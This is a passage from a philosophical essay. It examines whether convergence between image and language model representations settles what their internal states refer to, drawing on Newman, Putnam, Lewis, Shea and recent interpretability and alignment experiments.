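A natural remedy is to require the network's structure to match the structure of the things it represents, but this faces a problem that the mathematician Max Newman found in Bertrand Russell's work in 1928. Russell held that we know the physical world behind our perceptions only through its structure. Newman objected that knowing only the structure would tell us almost nothing, because any collection with the right number of members can have any structure.

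The proof is short. Let $S$ be a set of internal states with distances $d$, let $W$ be any set with the same number of things, and let $f$ be any one-to-one pairing of the states with the things. Now define a distance between things:

$$d_f(w, w') = d\big(f^{-1}(w),\, f^{-1}(w')\big)$$

If we pair each state with a different thing and define the distance between two things as the distance between their paired states, the pairing preserves every distance, whatever the things are. Four states that we would like to label *dog*, *wolf*, *car* and *lorry* can be paired with four days of the week just as well. If all we know is that some relation among the things has the same structure as the states, we know only how many things there are. Russell conceded this point in a letter to Newman.

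Hilary Putnam's permutation argument makes a related point about language. Let $\pi$ be any reshuffling of all the things that exist. Suppose each name that referred to $x$ now refers to $\pi(x)$, and each predicate is now true of $\pi(x)$ exactly when it was true of $x$. Every sentence then keeps its truth value. For example, if $\pi$ takes a dog called Rex to the Eiffel Tower, "Rex barks" now means that the Eiffel Tower is among the things $\pi$ takes barking things to, which is true exactly when Rex barks.

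In 1981 Putnam gave a version of the argument that preserves truth in every possible situation. He reinterpreted "cat" to refer to cherries and "mat" to refer to trees in the actual world, though the words may refer to other things in other situations. He chose the references so that "A cat is on a mat" remains true in exactly the situations where we would ordinarily call it true. Even a complete list of the situations in which a sentence is true would therefore not settle what its words refer to.

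Many people respond that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam replied that this only adds more sentences to interpret, and that the word "cause" is as open to reinterpretation as "cat". His critics answered that causation itself fixes reference, whatever the word "cause" means. The critics seem to be right, but accepting their answer means giving up the idea that structure is enough to fix reference.

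### Eight matches or one

Newman could choose the relation among the things after seeing the states, so he could pick one that matched. But the distances between states in two trained networks are already fixed, so they may or may not match. If they do, the number of ways to map one network's states onto the other's while preserving those distances depends on how symmetrical the arrangement is.

Suppose a network represents a dog, a wolf, a lorry and a car, in that order, as the corners of a square. A second network has an identical square, but we don't know which corner represents what. The dog can go to any of the four corners. The wolf must be next to it, which leaves two choices, and the lorry and the car then have only one place each. So 8 of the 24 possible matches preserve every distance, including one that swaps the dog with the lorry and the wolf with the car.

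Now suppose that the dog is at (0, 0), the wolf at (1, 0), the car at (0, 4) and the lorry at (3, 4). All six distances differ:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| dog and wolf | 1 |
| car and lorry | 3 |
| dog and car | 4 |
| wolf and car | 4.12 |
| wolf and lorry | 4.47 |
| dog and lorry | 5 |

If the unlabelled points of the second network have the same six distances, only one way of matching the points preserves them. The point that belongs to both the closest and the farthest pair must be the dog. The point closest to it is the wolf, the point farthest from it is the lorry, and the remaining point is the car.

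The match is unique only if the networks agree in enough detail, and the agreement between image and language models is mostly coarse. If we could tell only that two of the pairs are close and the other four are far apart, we could swap the dog with the wolf, the car with the lorry, or the animals with the vehicles without making the match worse, so there would again be eight equally good matches.

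Even a unique match between two networks does not determine what the states of either one represent. Suppose that certain corresponding states represent dogs in both networks, and others represent lorries. If we swap these two contents in both networks, each state still has the same content as its counterpart. The match is equally good, because it depends only on distances between states.

### Matching without paired data

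Most comparisons of image and language models rely on known pairs of pictures and captions. If the shared structure is detailed enough, it should be possible to recover the pairs from the distances alone.

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), Roads and Love explored this idea as an account of how children could learn the names of things without explicit teaching. They built separate sets of vectors from text and from the objects and sounds that occur together in images and recordings. According to Ramidi and Scharp, Roads and Love scored each possible match between two sets by correlating the similarities within one with those within the other. The score became a better guide to the correct match as the number of concepts grew. This makes sense because 4 concepts have 6 distances between them but 100 concepts have 4,950, so a wrong match has many more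 ways to fail. But 100 concepts also have about $10^{158}$ possible matches, which makes the best one very hard to find.

A few known pairs make the problem much easier. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Aho and colleagues in which a simulated learner had to match two new words with two new pictures. The learner compared them with concepts it already knew and was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

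Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched image categories to language categories without using any known pairs. For each category, they averaged an image model's vectors over its pictures and a language model's vectors over several sentences about it. They then looked for the match between the two sets of averages that best preserved the distances between categories. Ten categories have 3,628,800 possible matches, few enough to check them all.

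For most combinations of models, the best match got more categories right than the 10 per cent expected by chance. With the image model DINOv2 and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, it got 80 per cent of them right with one language model and all of them with another. One faster search method achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement over random matching in preserving distances, but got only 38 per cent of the categories right, so a match can preserve distances fairly well and still be mostly wrong.

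These tests still used human labels to sort the pictures into categories before averaging them. In a stricter test, Schnaus and colleagues had an algorithm group the CIFAR-10 pictures by similarity and then matched the ten groups to the ten category names. The best of six combinations of models classified 51.1 per cent of the pictures correctly and the worst 26.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent by chance. These results are good evidence that image and language models share enough structure to match some broad categories.

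The method does not yet work well for large numbers of categories. For sets of more than ten, Schnaus and colleagues chose categories that the image and language models arranged alike, a selection that required the correct pairs. Even then, accuracy fell as the sets grew, and the good results came mostly from sets of fewer than 40 categories. They could prove that a match was the best one only up to about that size. CLIP, which had learned from captioned pictures, did best at most sizes. They also note that symmetry can make several matches equally good, as in the square.

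Matching works on a much larger scale between models that all process text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a system called vec2vec to translate the vectors of one text encoder into those of another. It learned from a million short passages for each encoder, with no passage in common. Its training had several goals:

- The translated vectors should be so similar to real ones that another network can't tell them apart.
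- A vector translated into the other space and back should end up near where it started.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated the vector for a passage and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the other space belonged to the same passage. It did for 82 to 100 per cent of passages, depending on the pair of encoders. Three of the encoders were built on the same model, BERT, so in six of the twenty pairs the vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. In the other fourteen, accuracy without translation was no better than chance, so the high accuracy came from vec2vec.

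The training passages were questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia. On medical records, accuracy was often below 20 per cent and fell to 1 per cent for one pair of encoders. Even 1 per cent is far above chance (about 0.01 per cent), but these results are much worse than the main result. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

The first training goal uses both the distances between particular items and the density of vectors in each region of the space, which depends on how common different kinds of passage are. The success of vec2vec is therefore evidence that text encoders share detailed structure when they process similar collections of text, but it is only weak evidence that this structure is the world's. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data.

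### Passing content from one system to another

Jha and colleagues also showed that a match can reveal what a vector is about. Suppose someone steals a database of vectors without the texts or the encoder that produced them. The thief can infer the topics of the original texts by translating the vectors into the space of a familiar encoder. But this works only because the thief can give the familiar encoder words such as "sport" and see which vectors it produces. The inference therefore depends on both the match between the two encoders and the familiar encoder's connection to words that the thief understands.

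Ramidi and Scharp discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus wouldn't understand a message about coconuts, because it has no experience of them. Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could form vectors for its pictures, look for a transformation that matches them to its vectors for words, and so work out what the words refer to.

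The reply works only if, as Ramidi and Scharp themselves say, the octopus already knows what the vectors in one of the two spaces refer to. Its camera helps because light travels from objects to the lens, which is a causal connection, not a structural one. Without a camera, an octopus with two sets of messages from two pairs of islands could match the words perfectly and still not know what any of them referred to.

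### Do only natural relations count?

The relation in Newman's proof is artificial, since it makes two things 5 apart only because we paired them with states that are 5 apart. David Lewis used this kind of artificiality to answer Putnam in the 1980s, arguing that some properties and relations are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. Having a certain electric charge is a perfectly natural property, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of perfectly natural ones. For Lewis, of the interpretations that fit how a person uses their words or thoughts, the correct one assigns the most natural contents. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism, because natural properties seem to attract reference.

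This is a serious reply because it gives us a reason to prefer *dog* to *dog or horse in poor light*. It also lets us reject the days of the week as the contents of our four states, since no natural relation puts the days at those distances. And it avoids Putnam's complaint that we are only adding more sentences, because naturalness is supposed to belong to the world, not to our theory.

But a structure can match several natural relations in different ways. Take the four positions with six different distances, and remove the labels. State A is at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (0, 4) and D at (3, 4). Weight and top speed both seem natural enough, and these are plausible values for the four things:

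| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 30 | 40 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Top speed (km/h) | 45 | 60 | 200 | 90 |

For each of the 24 ways to assign the things to the states, we can compare the order of the six distances between states with the order of the six differences in weight. The best assignments have a rank correlation of 0.77. They make C the car and D the lorry, with A and B as the dog and the wolf in either order. If we use top speed instead, the best correlation is also 0.77, but C is the lorry and D is the car. Both comparisons separate the animals from the vehicles, but neither distinguishes the dog from the wolf. Which state matches the car depends on whether we use weight or top speed.

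A defender can reply that a real network's distances reflect many properties, and that with thousands of items only one assignment may fit them well. This may be enough to settle broad contents. But the defender must then explain why a particular mixture of weight, speed, shape and other properties is the right relation to compare with the network's distances, and such a mixture is not especially natural. Fodor and Lepore made a related point, that things are similar only in some respect. Two faces that are close in a space with an axis for nose width may be far apart if we replace that axis with one for body weight.

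Co-occurrence makes the choice harder because, under the assumptions of Huh and colleagues' theorem, the distances between a network's states depend on how often things occur together. The relation that best fits those distances may therefore be co-occurrence in the training data. An interpreter who looked for the best fit could conclude that the states represent kinds of picture or word, instead of the animals and vehicles that people photograph and write about.

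Naturalness can also favour the wrong content. Many biologists class dogs as a subspecies of the grey wolf, so the species that includes both is arguably a more natural kind than dogs alone. Suppose a state usually occurs in response to dogs but sometimes in response to wolves. If naturalness determines what the state represents, it may represent the whole species, and its response to a wolf would be correct, whereas that response would be an error if the state represented only dogs. This is a version of Fodor's disjunction problem in which the broader content is the more natural one.

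### Convergence as evidence of what is natural

Lewis's view leaves open how we could find out which properties are natural. One suggestion is that convergence is a sign of naturalness. If very different learners arrive at the same categories, perhaps that is because the world is divided that way.

The AI researcher John Wentworth defends a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that, for most parts of the world, a small summary contains nearly all the information that matters far away, and that many kinds of learner will find the same summaries. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas are useful at a distance, but the exact paths of its molecules are not. The hypothesis also holds that many everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind.

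Wentworth and David Lorell have given a mathematical version. Let $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ be parts of a system and $\Lambda$ a summary. The summary is natural if it meets two conditions. The parts must be independent of one another once we know the summary:

$$P(X_1, \ldots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$$

We must also be able to work out $\Lambda$ when any one part is missing. For a thousand flips of a biased coin, the coin's bias comes close to meeting both conditions. Once we know the bias, seeing one flip doesn't help us predict another, and any 999 flips give nearly the same estimate of the bias as all of them. If two learners make the same predictions about the parts and each has a summary that meets the conditions, either summary can be worked out from the other. For example, one learner might record the coin's bias as a 0.75 probability of heads and the other as odds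 of 3 to 1.

Wentworth's account gives a better reason to expect convergence than agreement between models alone, and it explains why models might ignore details that have few effects. Convergence would be good evidence of naturalness in Lewis's sense if learners rarely converged on anything unnatural, but models of molecules agreed closely about unfamiliar molecules that they represented badly, and the models grouped according to their design. Image and language models have also learned from data that people selected. The summaries that satisfy Wentworth's conditions depend on which parts the learner observes, so for captioned photographs they may include what people like to photograph.

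Someone could avoid this problem by defining natural properties as the ones learners converge on. Convergence would then guarantee naturalness only by definition, and we would have no independent reason to think that the states represent properties that are natural in this sense.

Even if models converge on natural properties in Lewis's sense, their structure does not determine which instances of those properties their states are about. In the coin example, the two learners' summaries are about the bias of a particular coin because the flips they observed came from that coin. Flips of another coin with the same bias could have produced the same summaries, which would then have been about the other coin's bias.

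## What else do theories of content require, and do converging models supply it?

If structure cannot settle which of two coins a summary is about, something else must settle it. Philosophers have proposed that what a state is about depends on its causes, its function, how the system uses it, or the interpretation that makes best sense of the system's behaviour. Convergence bears on each proposal differently.

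### Four views of what fixes content

Causal-informational theories hold that a state represents something it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire, provided it also meets a condition that allows for error. In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that a state's content is what it carries information about while the system is learning. If the state carried information about dogs during that period and a horse in poor light triggers it later, that is an error. Jerry Fodor proposed instead that a state's content is the cause on which its other causes depend. Horses in poor light trigger the state only because dogs do, but dogs would trigger it even if horses never did, so its content is *dog*.

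For these theories, convergence could be evidence that matching states in an image model and a language model have a common cause, such as dogs, that gives rise to both the pixels and the words. But the common cause need not be the content of either state. The image model's state could represent a pattern of pixels and the language model's a pattern of words, while dogs explain why the two patterns go together. We can exclude this only by assuming that matching states have the same content, which is what the argument from convergence is supposed to show. Alignment scores also record only responses to actual items, so convergence is no guide to whether a state meets Fodor's condition, which depends on what would trigger the state in other circumstances. Language models pose a further difficulty. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content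 in Large Language Models?*, notes that people often talk about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "dog" is a poor sign that a dog is nearby.

According to teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, content depends on function, and function depends on a history of selection. A frog snaps at small black flying things. Frogs have kept this habit because many of those things were flies, so the frog's state represents flies, and the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at something else that looks the same. One could also say that the habit survived because flies are nutritious, which would make the content *food*. For teleosemantics, convergence could be evidence that training gave the matching states the same function. That evidence would be weak, because states with the same structure can have different functions, and training rewards a language model for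 predicting words but an image classifier for choosing labels.

Classical teleosemantics also has trouble with anything that did not evolve. Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by lightning in a swamp. Since Swampman has no evolutionary history, his states would have no content, although he would behave just like the original. A neural network has no evolutionary history either. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory avoids this result by letting functions come from learning as well as evolution. Swampman would start without settled contents but could acquire them as he learned from his successes and failures.

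Shea's theory also gives structure a role. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with things in the world so that some pattern of relations stays the same. As Newman's objection shows, such pairings are easy to find, so Shea counts only those that a system exploits. Williams divides this requirement into two conditions. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relations between its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the relations in the world. A match between the colours of a person's neurons and some pattern in their surroundings would fail the first condition, because nothing in the brain responds to differences in colour between neurons. A match between distances in a frog's brain and the distances between asteroids in another galaxy would fail the second, because it would not help the frog to catch flies.

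Place cells in the rat's hippocampus seem to meet both conditions. Each cell is most active in one place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In some models of route planning, a rat finds a short path by searching the connections between these cells before it moves. The plan depends on those connections and works because they match the layout of the rat's surroundings. Convergence could be evidence that two networks contain similar internal relations, so researchers would know where to look for a correspondence of this kind. It would not show that the networks use those relations, or that they succeed because the relations match those between dogs and wolves and not just those between words.

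Interpretationists, such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system's states have the contents that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour would assign. On a good interpretation, the system is mostly right about its surroundings and mostly sensible in its actions. The system's internal structure matters only if it affects which interpretation is best. Convergence between two models could then be evidence that an interpretation of one would also work for the other, but models that behaved alike could share contents even if their internal representations differed. Interpretationists also tend to accept some indeterminacy, since two interpretations may be equally good.

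### Why higher alignment would not help

Comparing kernels cannot explain why a state has one content and not another, and Landau and Keren conclude that alignment measures cannot solve the disjunction problem. Suppose two image networks both group a murky photograph of a horse with photographs of dogs. Both networks are wrong if their states mean *dog*, but right if the states mean *dog or horse in poor light*. The vectors and the alignment score are the same in either case, so the score gives no reason to prefer one content to the other.

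They suggest that the study by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models can look more alike by chance, shows how this problem arises in practice. That seems to conflate two problems. Calibration removes similarity that two unrelated models would show by chance. But a state that responds to dogs and to horses in poor light really does correlate with both, and measuring alignment perfectly wouldn't change that.

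Landau and Keren do not conclude that neural networks lack content. They ask researchers to identify which states within a model carry it, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace what other parts of the model do with them. They also doubt that it makes sense to ask what a state represents without specifying a task. A stronger version of the platonic representation hypothesis might therefore be based on comparisons of the roles that states play when models carry out particular tasks. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the parts of a network produce its behaviour, could provide the evidence.

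### Meaning from shared experience

Ramidi and Scharp are more hopeful. They reject the platonic hypothesis but think the structure common to text, pictures and brain recordings helps explain how any of these get their meaning. They use Søgaard's remark about "mountain" and "trail" to explain how vectors trained only on text could mirror the world, and stress that the explanation is causal. Patterns among things cause patterns in human experience, which cause patterns in what people write and photograph, and models encode those patterns as vectors.

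In Ramidi and Scharp's example, two people look at a dog, and one photographs it while the other describes it. An image model turns the photograph's pixels into a vector, and a language model turns the description's words into another. According to Ramidi and Scharp, these representations are about the dog because the dog was involved in the right way in producing them. Words such as "dragon" and "and" can belong to the system without referring to anything, as long as people create and use the system as a whole through their interactions with the world.

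On this account, convergence results from the process that gives representations their meaning, so it could be evidence that the process has taken place, but it does not itself give them meaning. Convergence also doesn't distinguish words that refer to something from words that don't, because "dragon", which refers to nothing, also has similar neighbours in different models.

Much also depends on the phrase "in the right way", since the camera and the photographer were also involved in producing the photograph. Ramidi and Scharp say they offer only a sketch of a theory. The sketch also lacks a clear standard of error, so it does not yet explain why a vector that lies among the dog vectors would misrepresent a horse.

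### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) try to supply a standard of error. They adapt a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about computer programs that manipulate symbols. If someone tried to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, each string of characters would lead only to more characters, so it is hard to see how any of them could come to mean something to the learner. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but we can still ask how vectors that depend only on other vectors or words could be about anything else.

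Researchers use "grounding" for a word's connection with other words, with sensory and motor states, with entries in a database, or with what two speakers share in conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that all of these connect one representation with another, and so leave open how any representation comes to be about the world. Answering that question requires referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing it is about.

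They use an imaginary device, the sensorigraph, to argue that richer data would not be enough for reference. It records everything that a person sees, hears and does from birth. A network trained on recordings from millions of people learns to predict what comes next, and eventually generates streams of experience that nobody could tell from real ones. Its vectors for words would be closely tied to sights, sounds and movements. But like a language model, it would have learned only to continue records that people had produced, so this training would not make it refer to anything.

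If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, an image model's states need grounding just as much as a language model's do. We therefore can't assume that the image model's states are already about dogs and that the language model's states become about dogs by matching them. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that the shared structure Li and colleagues found is enough for grounding, except perhaps for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions.

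For other words, Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model also needs the right causes and the right history. The causes can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. On their view, a language model is one more link in such a chain of communication. The history comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. These people usually follow instructions to prefer truthful answers, so the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and it misrepresents the world when it produces a false one. It need not be right most of the time. An animal that often takes a harmless noise for a predator still represents predators, because missing a real one would be much worse for it than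 a false alarm.

On this account, training history matters more than convergence. The language models that Huh and colleagues compared with image models learned mainly by predicting text, and DINOv2, one of the image models, learned from pictures alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider models trained without human feedback less obvious candidates for grounded states. They allow that a prompt can briefly give such a model a function that involves the world by setting it a task, such as matching colour names to numerical codes. But the alignment studies mostly recorded how models processed captions, without setting any such task.

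Human feedback also raises a new disjunction problem. Raters reward answers they believe, so if they all accept a myth, training will reinforce it. One could say that the model's function is to produce true answers and that the raters made a mistake, or that its function is to produce answers that raters accept. These functions differ only where the raters are wrong, so agreement between models that learned from similar raters would not show which function is correct.

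*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection by asking what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately leave understanding aside. This is reasonable for the question of determinate content, because a state could be about dogs, and misrepresent a particular fox as a dog, in a system that understood nothing.

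### Truth or probable text

Williams applies Shea's conditions to language models. Suppose the distances between a model's vectors for colour words match the similarities between the colours. The model may be using this match, or it may be using only a match with the statistics of colour words, which reflect the colours. In the second case, the match with the colours would play no part in the model's success.

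Which correspondence contributes to success depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear of it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses a model's training to decide which task it has. Training on text prediction reinforces probable words whether or not they are true, while training on human feedback reinforces answers partly because they are true. On this basis, a model trained only on prediction has the task of producing probable text.

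Such a model might still represent the world as a means to its task. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start from the real capital and then change the answer. Williams proposes an experiment to test this, in which researchers would look for cases where the world and the text differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney", its largest city, than with "Canberra", its capital. The researchers would then adjust a layer's vectors to fit either the true country-capital pairs or the word statistics. If fitting the true pairs improved the model's performance more, that would suggest the model exploits its match with the world. Better performance means more probable words for a model trained only on prediction, and truer answers for one trained with human feedback.

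Existing experiments come close to this. Williams describes work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which a language model appeared to get from a country to its capital by adding a vector. The researchers took the vector that changed "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. The model then produced "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but the result suggests that some language models are sensitive to relations between their vectors, as Shea's theory requires.

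Chen, Gan and colleagues pushed a model's vectors for cities along directions associated with latitude and longitude. Moving a city's vector away from its true location made the model much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped only a little. Williams points out that the researchers scored answers by whether they were true, although these models had learned only to predict text, and that they did not test a rival structure based on word statistics. The experiment shows that the models use something that varies with location, but it does not show whether they use location itself.

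### Moving a word from one model to another

If two models share a structure and both use it, it should be possible to take a state from one, put it in the corresponding place in the other, and change what the second model does. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tried this. Instead of comparing how models respond to items, they compared what would make each model produce a given word. For a word $t$ and a layer $\ell$, they computed

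$$v_t = J_\ell^{\top} u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score the word at the output, and $J_\ell$ is a table of how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the final state, averaged over many texts. The vector $v_t$ points in the direction that raises the word's score most. In a model with two units per layer, for example, $v_t$ for the word "dog" might be (2, 1), so a small increase in the first unit would raise the score for "dog" twice as much as the same increase in the second.

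Murphy and Brostow compared these directions across 23 language models from five families. The average CKA, corrected for small samples, was 0.78 in late layers and 0.002 when they shuffled the words. Alignment rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off. They then fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should have side effects, such as promoting "puppy" more than "carburetor". The side effects of a rotated vector correlated with those of the receiving model's own vector (rank correlation 0.72 to 0.78), so the models shared much of this pattern.

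In the most striking test, Murphy and Brostow took directions from four language models, three of which had read only text, and rotated them into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. The rotation had not been fitted on the test words. They showed Qwen3-VL a picture with a dog in each half. They then took the direction for a new object, such as an elephant, subtracted the direction for a dog, and added the result to one half. The model reported the new object in that half only in 92 per cent of tests. It did so in 90 per cent when they used a real photograph of the new object instead, in 100 per cent when they used Qwen3-VL's own direction, and never when they used a rotation fitted on mismatched words.

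The added vector changed the model's answers about visual attributes as well as the name it gave the object. When the researchers asked about these attributes without naming the object, the answers shifted to fit the new object on 74 per cent of questions, compared with only 17 to 21 per cent when they mentioned the new object in the prompt instead of adding the vector. The effect also depended on the picture, since the same vector produced the new object's name only 38 per cent of the time on unrelated photographs.

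This is much stronger evidence of shared use than an alignment score, because the researchers changed a state and observed the result. It meets part of Shea's first condition, since the output clearly responds to the state's position. It does not show that the model compares that position with others, as the rat's brain may do with place cells. It also does not test whether the model succeeds because its structure matches the world. Qwen3-VL had learned from paired pictures and text, so its use of words was not independent of language.

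Rotated GloVe vectors, which are built only from word co-occurrence statistics, also had some effect. On whole pictures, they changed the answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for rotated vectors from language models. The language models had an advantage because their vectors have more dimensions, but they still reached 74 per cent when Murphy and Brostow limited the rotation to 300 dimensions, the same number as GloVe. Something beyond simple co-occurrence therefore seems to contribute, though it could be a subtler regularity in the text.

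To remove the influence of paired text, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained only on pictures and numbered categories. A rotated direction from a language model raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold relative to the others. The method also worked in reverse, from classifier to language model, for all 437 pairs of models. But on a logarithmic scale, the effect on the classifiers was only 23 per cent as large as the effect of their own directions. About two-thirds of this effect was common to closely related categories. The intended category rose more than all its close relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. The shared use is thus mostly as coarse as the shared similarity structure, and would do little to distinguish *dog* from *dog or dog-like fox*.

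The method failed for DINOv2 and DINOv3. Their directions agreed with those of language models less than directions from networks with random layers did, and agreement fell as the models grew. Murphy and Brostow conclude that this kind of alignment seems to require training for a meaningful output, such as words or categories. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have no such output, so the researchers had to add one, and a different method might find more agreement. But many of the studies that found convergence used DINOv2 as their image model, and there is not yet evidence that it and language models use the structure they share in the same way. The classifiers that do show shared use learned their categories from people.

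### Agreement without shared reasoning

*Convergence Without Understanding* reports less encouraging results for language models. Its main comparison covers 14 models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models' representations were more alike on problems that most models failed (average CKA 0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830). They were also more alike in pairs of models that gave different answers (0.951) than in pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

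Except in mathematics, the models were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. If they were alike because they represented the world correctly, we might expect them to be most alike where they succeed. The study suggests that models spread their attention more evenly over the text on hard problems, which leaves less room for differences between them. In mathematics, CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The study proposes that this is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, but treats the explanation as post hoc and in need of its own test. A model can also represent what a problem is about and still fail to solve it, so the pattern is better evidence about reasoning than about the content of particular states.

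The study then divided each model's layers at the first point where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. This suggests that models encode a problem similarly but work out the answer differently. But another comparison in the study gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop may depend on how one divides the layers. Murphy and Brostow found that agreement between language models rose with depth, though they compared single words rather than whole reasoning problems, which may explain the difference.

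The study tested whether models use the information they share. It trained a probe to predict from one model's vectors whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model, where its predictions were right 66 per cent of the time. Removing the information the probe relied on changed only 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent in a larger sample, so the shared information seemed to have little effect on what the models did.

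This is an example of structure that a system contains but hardly uses, like the colours of neurons, but it does not show that models make no use of shared structure in general. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time, so the probe had found very little to remove. Information about whether an answer will be correct is also different from information about dogs or cities, and a model may not need to use it. The study notes that models could also use the information in a non-linear form that this method would miss.

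Its comparison of trained and untrained language models is more damaging to the argument from convergence. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained ones. The nearest-neighbour score, which width does not inflate, showed the same pattern, with 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. Teleosemantic theories and Shea's imply that an untrained network's states have no content, because nothing has yet given them a function. Since two such networks can still have very similar structures, high similarity is not enough for content on these theories. A rise in similarity during training would be better evidence than the level of similarity.

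Murphy and Brostow did find that training increased similarity in one comparison. The CKA between directions was 0.78 for fully trained language models, but 0.57 when they replaced the models' inner layers with random ones and kept the trained output vectors. So the effect of training on similarity between language models may depend on whether one compares their responses to whole problems or the directions that promote words. Neither result establishes whether training makes image and language models more alike, since these usually differ more in design than two language models do.

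### The same behaviour from different internals

Models can also behave alike without sharing a structure. *Convergence Without Understanding* cites a 2025 proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe that similarity of function and similarity of representation can be completely independent in deep linear networks, where one layer can undo another's changes to the distances between items.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network splits what could be a single piece of knowledge into several, and entangled if changing one piece also changes behaviour that should be independent of it. For example, a network might recognise dogs on grass with one set of units and dogs indoors with another, and the second set might also affect how it recognises sofas. On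 ordinary pictures, it could still give the same answers as a network with a single state for dogs. This hypothesis opposes the common belief that representations improve as models grow, a view the paper associates with Huh and colleagues, among others.

If the hypothesis is right, Landau and Keren's request to identify the states that carry content will be hard to meet, because there may be no single state that represents dogs. An interpretationist might not see this as a problem, since both networks would behave as if they recognised dogs. On Shea's theory, however, each of the two sets of units could have a narrower content, such as *dog on grass*, or the two sets could have content only together.

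*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that model stitching may be too forgiving a test of whether two networks use their states in similar ways if the stitching layer is trained only on the final output. Such a layer can exploit irregularities in how the receiving network reaches its decisions. *Functional alignment can mislead*, a 2025 study of stitching by Smith, Mannering and Marcu cited in *Model Alignment Search* (2025), gives a similar warning in its title.

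Structure and use are still somewhat connected. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) argues mathematically that kernel alignment limits the error that remains after stitching. Close alignment can therefore make one model's states usable by another, but successful stitching does not show that the models were closely aligned.

### Which contents remain possible

Suppose an image model has a state that occurs for most photographs of dogs and a few of dog-like foxes, and a language model has a state in the matching position. Theories of content differ on what convergence could help rule out as the content of these states.

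| Theory | What convergence could help to exclude | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-informational | A pattern of pixels or words, if matching states must share a content | *dog*; *dog or dog-like fox*; *scene in which someone noticed a dog* |
| Teleosemantic | Very little without knowing what training rewarded | *dog*; *what people label a dog*; *context in which the word "dog" is likely* |
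| Shea's theory | Broad alternatives, such as *lorry*, once interventions show that both models use the shared structure | The same three, depending on the task |
| Interpretationist | Contents that would make similar behaviour in both models hard to understand | Any contents that fit the behaviour equally well |

Convergence contributes most under a causal-informational theory combined with the assumption about shared contents. That assumption is least plausible under theories that appeal to function, because the two models may have different tasks. If the image model learned to label pictures and the language model learned only to predict text, a state in the image model could mean *dog* while its counterpart in the language model meant *context in which the word "dog" is likely*. Moving a vector between the models, as Murphy and Brostow did, would not show that the vector kept its content.

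None of the theories lets convergence rule out Quine's alternatives to *dog*, such as *undetached dog part*, because these alternatives apply whenever *dog* does. The way a system uses a representation might help in some cases. For example, if a system counts one where there is a single dog with many parts, that seems to favour *dog*. Quine would reply that we can reinterpret the counting too, so that "one" applies to all the parts of a single dog, and more agreement between models would not answer him.

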